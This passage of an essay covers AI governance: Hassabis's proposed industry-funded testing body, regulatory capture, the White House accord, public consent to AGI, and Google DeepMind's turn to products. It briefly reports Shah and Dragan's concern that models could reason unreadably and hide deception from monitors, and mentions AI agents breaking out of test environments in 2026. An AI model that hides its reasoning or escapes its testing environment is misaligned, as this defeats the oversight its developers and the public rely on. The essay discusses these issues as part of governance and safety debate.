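Hassabis's rivals liked the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a thoughtful proposal from Demis", according to Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'*, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk also praised it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Agreement among such fierce competitors may mean that the industry needs rules. It may also mean that none of them expected these rules to restrict them much, particularly after they had watched the government freeze Anthropic's models overnight.

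That suspicion is part of a familiar charge, regulatory capture. People use the term both when large companies get rules passed that small competitors can't afford to follow and when companies gain control of their regulator.

The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* points out that Hassabis exempts non-frontier models, such as those from startups and universities, and says that this sidesteps the accusation. The exemption does answer the complaint about small competitors, at least for now, because a startup with a modest model would not have to fill in forms or wait a month. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label, which he described to Axios as a "prestige kind of asset". That may be true while testing is voluntary. Once companies must pass testing to sell their models, a company whose model is just above the threshold has a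 reason to make it do slightly worse on the benchmarks.

The exemption will also be hard to maintain as the technology spreads. Suppose the threshold is a score of 70 and only five companies reach it in 2026. By 2028 a university group reaches 70 with a model that anyone can download. If the body has raised the threshold to 90 to keep pace with the best models, the university's model is exempt, although it is as good at hacking as the ones that alarmed Washington. If the threshold is still 70, the group faces the same process as Google. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months, so this could happen soon. Thomas proposes that the government test open models at public expense and keep a register of those it has cleared, which would protect the public without bankrupting the university.

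But the exemption doesn't address who controls the regulator. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money, and only a handful of companies would not be exempt. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget. If five laboratories paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the AI body's income, and any of them could threaten to leave during the voluntary stage.

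Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid private agencies to grade the mortgage investments they created, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a bank that disliked its grade could take its business to another agency, whereas a laboratory required by law to pay a single body couldn't. Compulsory fees would therefore remove much of the danger, but Hassabis's scheme wouldn't have them at the start, when the body would be hiring its staff and writing its first tests.

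The practical argument for using the industry's money is that the government can't pay AI engineers enough. Thomas puts the pay of a good one at about $1 million a year, so 300 of them would cost $300 million. The government could easily afford that, but Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. There are better ways to use the companies' money than having them pay the body directly. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set in law so that they couldn't cut off the body's funding after a bad test result. Google would still pay a good deal of the levy, since it runs one of the largest cloud businesses. Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would not let any of its money go to the people who define what "safe" means.

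The board offers some protection too. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of its members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. But a small majority is easily lost. On a board like FINRA's, the 10 industry governors would win 12 to 10 if two of the 12 outside governors voted with them. Eminent scientists aren't necessarily independent either. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, one worked for Google and another for Facebook, each for about a decade. Thomas would rather have people who are good at adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than distinguished professors.

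Companies can also influence a regulator without paying it anything. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's version of the body lets the company help define what counts as an AI problem. Hassabis's tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Even honest testers would have no reason to fail a model over jobs, privacy or inequality, the issues on which Nguyen and colleagues think the body would lose the public's trust. The essay leaves such questions to society as a whole. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, sensibly concludes from the history of finance that a self-regulatory body can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

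### Would China accept an American test?

In *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards*, ITPro doubted that China would take notice of an American standards body. A month earlier, China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

Hassabis does offer foreign companies one reason to comply, since they couldn't otherwise deploy frontier models in the American market. That could work quite well for business customers, because a law could forbid American cloud companies to host a foreign model until the model had passed, and most large firms would obey. It would work less well for individuals, who could use the model through a foreign website or, if it was open, download a copy. A Chinese company with no customers in America would have no reason to submit its models.

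Three days after the essay, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. This is a weak argument against the tests Hassabis described, because they would add a delay of at most 30 days to the months it takes to build a model. It would be a stronger argument against a long slowdown that China didn't join.

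America's allies might be easier to persuade, though experts disagree about how much a private body would help. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests that other countries may be more willing to accept an independent system than one run solely by the American government (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by the industry set international standards. Both could be right, because allies could prefer a private body to a government one and still not want it to set those standards. Google's own white paper proposes long-term reciprocity, in which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. Britain already tests models through its AI Security Institute, so it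 could perhaps join such an arrangement early.

### A smaller plan than CERN

The standards body would ask far less of the companies than the CERN for AGI that Hassabis had called his dream in January. The companies would keep building AGI separately and in competition, and would hand over each result for up to a month. Semafor discussed the essay alongside "Plan A", a proposal from influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Under Hassabis's proposal, the body might coordinate a slowdown only if matters became serious enough.

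A compulsory test would still change the prisoners' dilemma he described at Stanford, in which each laboratory gains by releasing a model while its rival is still testing. Neither laboratory would gain by skipping a test it had to pass before selling in America. But the laboratory that finished training first could still be first to take the test and reach the market, so the race to finish training would continue as before.

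The smaller plan has two advantages: the United States could start it alone, and a body with several years' experience of testing models would be useful to any later international project. By then scientists would have learned which tests work. Hassabis had said at Stanford that they couldn't yet agree on a short list of tests.

### From a regulator to an accord

Bessent's plan did not advance quickly. In September he told a congressional committee that the large laboratories must not be allowed "regulatory capture" and urged Congress not to exempt them from liability for what they built, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Ten days later Trump announced that Bessent would not become his AI czar, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*. Trump had repeatedly argued that more regulation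 was unnecessary.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies instead signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Pichai signed for Google, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is voluntary and sets out four layers of control for each company: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that these steps will eventually become law.

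| | Who must take part | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | FINRA's examiners | a fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Hassabis's body, first stage | nobody | the body and federal agencies | the company may release the model anyway |
| Hassabis's body, second stage | anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | the same, eventually with hidden tests | no deployment in the US |
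| White House accord | nobody | the company and an outside auditor | the company is supposed to fix the problem |

Google already had internal councils that reviewed its research and products, so the first two layers probably required little new of it. The outside auditor could matter more. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Google can presumably choose its own auditor, and one that wants to keep Google's business has a reason not to be too strict. The credit ratings had the same weakness, which a single compulsory body would have avoided. The directors' committee has a similar limitation, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes and would have a large say in who sat on it.

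The accord is still better than nothing, because a company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it embarrassing to skip one, and a future law could build on the arrangement. But it gives nobody the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which Hassabis had wanted the standards body to have eventually.

In October, Hassabis said in a Wall Street Journal profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation," according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He was arguing against writing rules before people understand the technology better, but opponents of regulation could easily use the remark. The paper found it hard to reconcile with the warning he had just given in Dublin.

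The remark can't be true of every wrong regulation. A rule that delayed each release by a month and caught only one dangerous model in three would be bad, but probably better than none. Hassabis may have meant detailed laws that the technology soon outgrows, and his July proposal tries to avoid those by starting with voluntary tests and revising them often. If so, he had not changed his mind. But he also writes in his essay that progress is outpacing our understanding of the technology. If that continues, a government that waits to understand AI before regulating it will not act until after AGI has arrived.

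Members of Congress, meanwhile, had several rival plans. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-wrote the Act, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. In October the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell proposed that a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, write the standards instead, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

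Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described on 5 November. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That power is much narrower than the term "aviation-style regulator" suggests. Baker Botts called the draft one of several competing proposals before Congress. Hassabis had wanted his standards body to be operating by the end of the year, but nobody appears to have founded it by December.

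## What part would society have in decisions about AGI?

In his July essay, Hassabis writes that "every part of society" should come together to answer questions such as who would earn money once machines did most of the work and what people would do with their time. The standards body he proposed would not have dealt with these questions, which he says "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone".

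Taking part could mean anything from reading an article about AGI to voting on whether Google may build it. A company can inform people of its plans, consult them before it decides, let them choose among several options, or give them a veto. The planner Sherry Arnstein drew up a longer scale of this kind in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She regarded informing and consulting as tokenism when people had no way to ensure that anyone acted on their views.

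### What Hassabis and Legg leave to other people

Hassabis seems to offer the public a decision on economics and values, since he writes about "resolving" these questions. But he doesn't explain how every part of society would do this, or what would happen if a country chose an economic model that Google disliked. By using the word "alone", he also keeps a share of the decision for technologists.

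He gives the public a much smaller role in deciding whether to build AGI. Public discussion has to happen in "this precious window before AGI arrives", and he treats that arrival as something to prepare for. When he talks about slowing down, he leaves the decision to laboratories, governments or the standards body. Even the joint project he described at Davos would consult the public only through experts.

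Legg also turns mainly to experts. Dagens' *The ethical battle behind the race to build smarter AI* reports that he told the Guardian a company making a widget may not need a moral philosopher, but he can't see how anyone who takes AGI seriously could ignore ethical questions. His December 2025 interview with Hannah Fry, *The arrival of AGI*, had separate parts on ethics, social and economic change, and the future of work, which covered what AGI will do to society once it comes. Neither man appears to have said publicly that ordinary people may decide whether or when somebody builds it.

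| Statement | Who takes part | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's July essay, on economics, values and meaning | every part of society | decide, though by no stated procedure |
| Hassabis at Davos, on a joint project | philosophers, economists and social scientists | advise |
| Legg to the Guardian, on ethics | moral philosophers | advise |
| Hassabis's July essay, on a slowdown | frontier labs and a standards body | decide, with no role for the public |

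Hassabis's essay deals with the technical problems before the human ones. The blogger kwnorton objects in *Days of Future Past* that the human questions are already part of the engineering, because somebody has to choose what counts as a capability and what a model learns to reward. The objection is right. Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant for advice about contraception and doesn't want her parents to know. The assistant could help her, refuse, or urge her to talk to them, and families would disagree about which is best. Google has to choose a default before it releases the assistant, so it can't leave this question until after AGI.

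Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, has raised the same problem. He argues that better code can't solve it, since someone must first choose which values a system should follow. Dagens reports that he asks "who has the right to make these decisions". Hassabis and Legg have so far answered mostly by calling for a wider discussion.

### The DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind's leaders set up the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026 as a place for public debate about AGI. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika are its directors, and Legg is also its managing editor. It publishes essays by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Curi's *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026) reports that the directors write in their introduction that "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" are needed to reach a consensus on how society should deal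 with AGI. They want answers from the social sciences, the humanities, the arts and governments, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026).

The institute opened with three new essays and a reprint of Hassabis's July proposal. Stephen Cave, a Cambridge academic, was the only contributor from outside Google. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse isn't enough. If AGI is going to transform society, "we must decide what transformations we want". He recommends a pragmatic utopianism, with humility learned from the turmoil of the twentieth century. By "we" he means more than the laboratories, and he leaves open whether the transformation has to happen.

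In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) are more specific. The two Google DeepMind economists compare eleven policies for coping with the disruption AI may cause. They ask how much each policy would protect people's welfare, how well it would hold up in different futures and how feasible it is. They also ask how much democratic power and control over their own lives it would give people.

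A related Google DeepMind working paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax. Under this tax, the government pays people who earn little and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the full payment is $20,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. A translator who loses all her work gets $20,000. If she then earns $10,000, her payment falls to $15,000 and she has $25,000 altogether. The payment stops once she earns $40,000.

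The researchers used what they call an automated, multi-agent method to compare the measures, which presumably means that AI agents did much of the evaluation. This is a reasonable way to explore many options quickly. But the translator might prefer a guaranteed job to a payment, even if the payment left her better off financially. How much weight a job deserves is a political question, and economists have no special authority to answer it, with or without such software.

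The essay on safety is the clearest test of whether the institute can bind Google. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, want people to still be able to read the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer, because it can reveal deception. Newer designs may let models reason more in numbers that nobody can read. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, Shah and Dragan suggest limiting how many steps in a row a model can compute without leaving a readable trace. Alternatively, developers could be required to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor.

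Suppose Google's engineers find that a model with ten times as much hidden reasoning is much better at writing software. Shah and Dragan could object inside the company, and journalists could quote their essay, but the essay would not oblige Google to do anything. The institute's pieces are "conversation starters" that "should not be read as Google's official view", according to a disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute home page. The disclaimer lets the writers disagree with Google without anyone mistaking their opinion for company policy.

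The institute's home page doesn't mention funding. Google presumably pays for it, since the institute began as a project of Google and Google DeepMind researchers and all three directors hold senior jobs at Google or Alphabet. Google could therefore cut the institute's budget or close it, as it closed its outside council in 2019. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the directors told readers that contributors "will not always agree". An essay arguing that Google should stop trying to build AGI would be a good test of this, but none of the launch essays takes that position.

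Imas later wrote *The Economics of Intelligence* with Legg and Andrew Koh, and describes it as an attempt to work out when better AI changes the whole economy. They distinguish competence, how good an agent is at particular skills such as coding, from coordination, how well agents work together. An economy can look almost unchanged while agents become very competent, because companies still have to organise the work. If coordination becomes easy enough, companies could grow far larger than they are today.

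The economists also expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment. This matters for public debate because politicians and newspapers pay a lot of attention to the unemployment rate. If the economists are right, people could be losing bargaining power for some time before that rate rose.

The institute informs the public and may consult experts in other fields. Its home page has essays but no way for readers to reply. Legg leads Google's AGI Safety Council and Hassabis advises on the company's research, so they can introduce good ideas from the essays there, but they would choose which ones.

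### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's researchers have also studied how members of the public could choose principles for AI. In a 2023 paper on the "veil of ignorance", Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues asked people to play an online game in groups of four, in which each player harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. The players chose whether the assistant should raise the group's total harvest or help whoever was worst off. Those who chose without knowing which field they would get were more likely to favour the worst off, and many kept to their choice after they found out.

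The "Habermas Machine" deals with disagreement between people who already know where they stand. DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that a rule is legitimate if everybody it affects could accept it after free and equal discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described the system in *Science* in October 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works like this:

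1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
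6. The models repeat the process with the criticisms added, and the members vote on the results.

The voting rule favours drafts that most people can live with. Suppose five people discuss whether companies should need a licence to train an AGI. Draft A would require a licence for every large model, draft B only for the very largest, and draft C for none. The second model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, one would rank them B, C, A, and two would rank them C, B, A. Although only one person puts B first, B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so the rule picks B.

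More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In the main comparison, one member of each group acted as a mediator and, like the machine, wrote statements for the group. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and found its statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms while still reflecting what the majority wanted. The researchers then got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to match the British population.

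These results are good, but 56% is a modest majority, and the human mediators were untrained participants. An experienced mediator might have done better than the machine. The assembly was also the same team's work, so it wasn't an independent replication. DeepMind acknowledged that the system couldn't check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. If all five people in a group believed that AGI already existed, the machine could help them agree on a false statement.

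The participants never spoke to each other, either. That helps shy people and keeps the loudest person from dominating, but part of the value of a discussion is having to explain yourself to someone who disagrees and learning why they do. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution expert at University College London, raised this concern when the study came out. She also worried that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement that affected them badly.

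Whoever runs the system also has some hidden power. In the example, the five people could choose among three kinds of licence. If the model never drafted a fourth statement saying that nobody should build AGI, that position could not win, however popular it was. Members could demand it in their criticisms, but they would depend on the model to act on the demand. If Google used its own model to run a debate about its own AGI, critics would reasonably want to see every draft and have someone outside Google check them.

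Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object more generally in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024) that people should keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, because taking part has value in itself and because the losing side needs to be able to see that the procedure is fair. They are more comfortable with citizens using the models to find information and hold politicians to account. On this view, the Habermas Machine would be acceptable for preparing a debate on AGI but not for settling it.

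The machine only produces a statement, and somebody still has to act on it. Ireland showed how a small discussion can lead to a real decision. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. The government then held a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change. Google could make a smaller commitment of this kind without waiting for a law, such as promising not to release an AGI until a randomly chosen assembly had considered it and Google had answered the assembly's objections in public.

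Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the most widely supported rules. The participants affected what a model did, which goes beyond publishing essays. But Anthropic decided what to do with the model and what to ask the participants. It asked them how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

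### The case for asking first

Lazar and Alex Pascal take up that bigger question in *AGI and Democracy* (2024), a paper for Harvard's Ash Center. They ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all. The case for asking people first goes roughly as follows:

1. Building AGI could put everyone at risk of losing their livelihood, or even their life.
2. People may not impose such a serious risk on others without their agreement, or at least the agreement of a fair political process.
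3. Buying or refusing a product doesn't count, because people who never use an AGI would still live with its effects.
4. Asking after somebody has built it is too late, because the decision that created the risk has already happened.

Therefore the public should have a chance to refuse before anyone builds AGI.

The second step is the most controversial. Hassabis compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire. Nobody held a vote before engineers built power stations or the internet, and most people are glad they went ahead. There would be very few inventions if everyone had to agree to each one that might hurt somebody.

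But Hassabis also expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years, that would mean a much larger upheaval in eight. Countries adapted to earlier inventions by making laws as the damage became clear, and they would have little time to do that with AGI. The Industrial Revolution is also a poor precedent for consent. Most British workers had no vote at the time, and Parliament took decades to limit children's working hours in the mills. The much greater wealth of their descendants doesn't show that the workers had no right to a say.

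A second objection is that voters have already consented to AGI by electing governments that could ban it but choose not to. This would be more persuasive if AGI had been a major election issue, because someone who votes on taxes and immigration hasn't agreed to anything about AGI. Few people want a referendum on every technology, and legislatures can consent on voters' behalf, but only if they debate the question and are free to say no.

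The demand for prior consent became much better known on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, were among the first to sign. Hassabis and Legg, who had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, were not among the prominent signatories. Their absence doesn't prove they reject public consent, since executives have many reasons to avoid petitions. But unlike the 2023 statement, which made no specific demands of Google, this one would have given the public a way to stop the company from developing superintelligence.

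The statement covers only machines that far outperform people at nearly every mental task, so a company could build Legg's minimal AGI, and perhaps even Hassabis's AGI, without breaking the ban. It also doesn't say how much support counts as strong buy-in, or whether 55% of Americans in favour would be enough if the other 45% were terrified. A parliament would need to set a threshold before anyone knew the result, or each side would choose the one that suited it.

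There may also be no clear moment to ask the public whether it wants AGI. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, a later DeepMind Institute essay, suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. If so, AGI could arrive without any laboratory launching it. For example, a bank's agents might start dealing with a supplier's agents, and after a few thousand such connections the whole network might do things that nobody had approved. Bratton and colleagues conclude that people must learn to govern such networks and live within them. A public that wanted to be able to refuse AGI would have to tie its decision to something easier to observe, such as the computing power a company uses for training or the number of agents it lets work together without supervision.

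### What people tell pollsters

Polls suggest that many Americans would refuse AGI, or at least delay it, if they had the power. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was "proven safe and controllable", or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

The question's wording probably helped produce the 64%. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe with people who would never accept it, although the two groups want quite different policies. It's also easy to ask for proof when the question doesn't mention the downsides of waiting. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, so it had an interest in the result.

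Gallup did mention a downside in a spring 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in AI. It asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence that people will accept some delay, but it doesn't show that they want a ban, and slower AI is still a fairly painless sacrifice. A harder question would be whether they would wait ten years for safer AGI if waiting delayed new cancer treatments by five.

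In the same year, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. A person who worries about schoolchildren using chatbots could count as concerned without having any view on AGI.

These polls don't cover who should decide. A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute came closer to that question, with 88% saying it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. These respondents want someone to have that power, but they may be content to leave it to a regulator. All of these surveys predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments, so opinion may have changed since.

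### Would the public decide well?

Most people know little about how AI works, but they can learn what they need to know for a particular decision. A quick poll doesn't give them time to do that and reach a considered judgement. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which involves combining genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After spending months questioning scientists on both sides, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the national rules, and the council agreed.

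The residents had to understand what might go wrong and judge whether the precautions were adequate and the benefits worth the risk, but they didn't need to be able to do the experiments. Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology, so their caution does not seem to have done the field much harm. AGI would be a harder case because companies keep many details of their models secret, whereas the Cambridge board could visit the laboratories and read the science. Any panel on AGI would need the right to see test results and question the engineers.

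Experts can also settle less than usual here, because they disagree. If they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was one in a million, most people would sensibly trust them. When some experts think it is tiny and others think it is 20%, laypeople have to choose whom to believe. Even if the exact risk were known, people would still have to decide how much risk was worth taking to cure diseases.

A harder problem is which public should decide. AGI would affect about eight billion people, and they disagree about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States.

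If every country had to agree, any one of almost 200 governments could prevent AGI, while a simple majority vote of the world's people could impose it on countries that feared it. In practice, the decision would fall to the countries where the leading laboratories are. An American vote would give a say to about 4% of the world's population, and China has no free national elections. Manyika told Curi that "Humanity has to be a part of this", and that he didn't know how to think about safety country by country. There is no world parliament, but giving 4% of people a say is still more democratic than letting a few companies decide alone.

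Public refusal may not stop rivals, however. In 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point not to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. The vote shows that a public can refuse a technology even after a company has spent a fortune on it. It also shows how limited a refusal can be, because it had no effect on Austria's neighbours. Czechoslovakia later began building reactors at Temelín, near the Austrian border.

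The Austrians had at least removed the danger of an accident at Zwentendorf. A small country that refused to build AGI would remove much less danger, because a system built elsewhere could reach it over the internet. A refusal by the United States would remove more, because it would stop most of the leading developers, which are American. Chinese companies would then have time to catch up, so many Americans might agree to refuse only if China did too. Voters could attach that condition, as a company can. They could also refuse for a limited period and use the time to find out whether China was willing to talk.

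## How did competition after ChatGPT change Google DeepMind?

Competitors have greatly changed what Google DeepMind builds, though no electorate has voted on it. In 2022 DeepMind was a research laboratory that had made a champion Go program and a free database of protein structures. By late 2026 it was making Gemini, an assistant with a billion users. Hassabis directed most of that change, then stopped running the laboratory while it was struggling to keep up with its rivals.

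### From laboratory to product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google could have offered something similar. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and both Google and DeepMind had unreleased chatbots. Once ChatGPT was out, people could take their questions to it instead of Google's search engine, and Google declared a "code red", as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Search pays for much of what Alphabet does, and even in the third quarter of 2026 it brought in $63.4 billion of the company's $127.6 billion in revenue, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

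Google rushed to release a rival chatbot, Bard, which it announced on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The episode is a small example of how companies skip basic checks when they rush, since an astronomer could have caught the mistake quickly.

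At the time, Google was paying for two laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, that were training separate language models. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged them under Hassabis and made Jeff Dean Google's chief scientist. The laboratories' first big joint project was Gemini, a family of models that could work with text, images and sound together. The merger came two years after Hassabis had told his staff that the talks on independence were over. The merger gave him control of nearly all of Google's frontier research and better access to its computers, but the laboratory now had to supply models for Google's products.

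The first Gemini models appeared in December 2023, and Google renamed Bard after them two months later. In October 2024 Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind, so that one organisation did the research, trained the models and ran the consumer product. In April 2025 Hassabis put Josh Woodward, who had overseen a popular note-taking tool, in charge of the app to broaden its appeal, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*. Hassabis often says he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, but he tried to win the race once it had started.

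This worked for a while. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat its rivals on many tests, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Google put the model into its search engine the day it was released, whereas earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach its most popular products, according to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025). Koray Kavukcuoglu, then the laboratory's chief technology officer, told Albergotti that the teams worked so closely together that they were ready to release products as soon as the model was finished.

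Releasing a model on the day it is finished is impressive engineering, but it removes the weeks or months people had to find problems before the model reached Google's largest audience. Google hadn't intended that delay as a safety measure, but it served as one. Hassabis's July 2026 proposal would give outside testers up to 30 days with a finished model, so Google would have to restore some of the delay.

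### Who got the computing power?

Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, was $52.5 billion in 2024, and by autumn 2025 the company planned to spend $91 billion to $93 billion that year, according to CNA's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*. The forecast for 2026 is $195 billion to $205 billion, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027. The upper figure for 2026 is about $560 million a day, which is more than DeepMind lost in all of 2017, a loss that helped Google justify refusing it independence.

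Research doesn't necessarily get more computing power when Google's total grows, because Google uses the same kinds of chips to train models, run experiments, answer users and serve cloud customers. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, Hassabis said that Google would need many more data centres, and not just for training, because so many people wanted to use Gemini (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). By October 2026 Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

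Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 of them to answer users, which leaves 60,000 for training and research. Over a year, use quadruples while engineers halve the computing each answer needs. Answering users now takes 80,000 chips, so unless the laboratory buys more, only 20,000 are left for training and research. A successful product therefore gives the company a reason to spend more, even if nobody there decides to neglect research.

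Google also supplies chips to a competitor, Anthropic, which has committed to using up to a million of them, and Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in the company and had paid $10 billion of that by August, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. If Anthropic wins the race, Google will still make money from its chips and its shares. That should make losing a little less frightening, but it doesn't seem to have slowed Google down.

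Competing in AI has become expensive even for Alphabet. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.9 billion more than its businesses brought in, the first such gap in its 22 years on the stock market. In the third quarter the gap grew to $9.1 billion. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports both figures. On 29 October, the day after the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13.7%, the biggest drop on record, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record*. Investors disliked the missed profit forecast and slower advertising growth as well as the spending. Alphabet's published figures don't show how it divides computing power between Gemini and other research.

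Investors had also sold the shares in July, when a model was late. Google's managers therefore have to worry about both spending too much and falling behind, and a model that sells well is the obvious way to ease both worries.

### What happened to the AlphaFold team?

Staff moves are better evidence of how research changed than spending totals are. In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, the work that won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time ones had left the company. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* gives the details. Some of those who stayed were working on Gemini, and others had moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or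 Isomorphic Labs.

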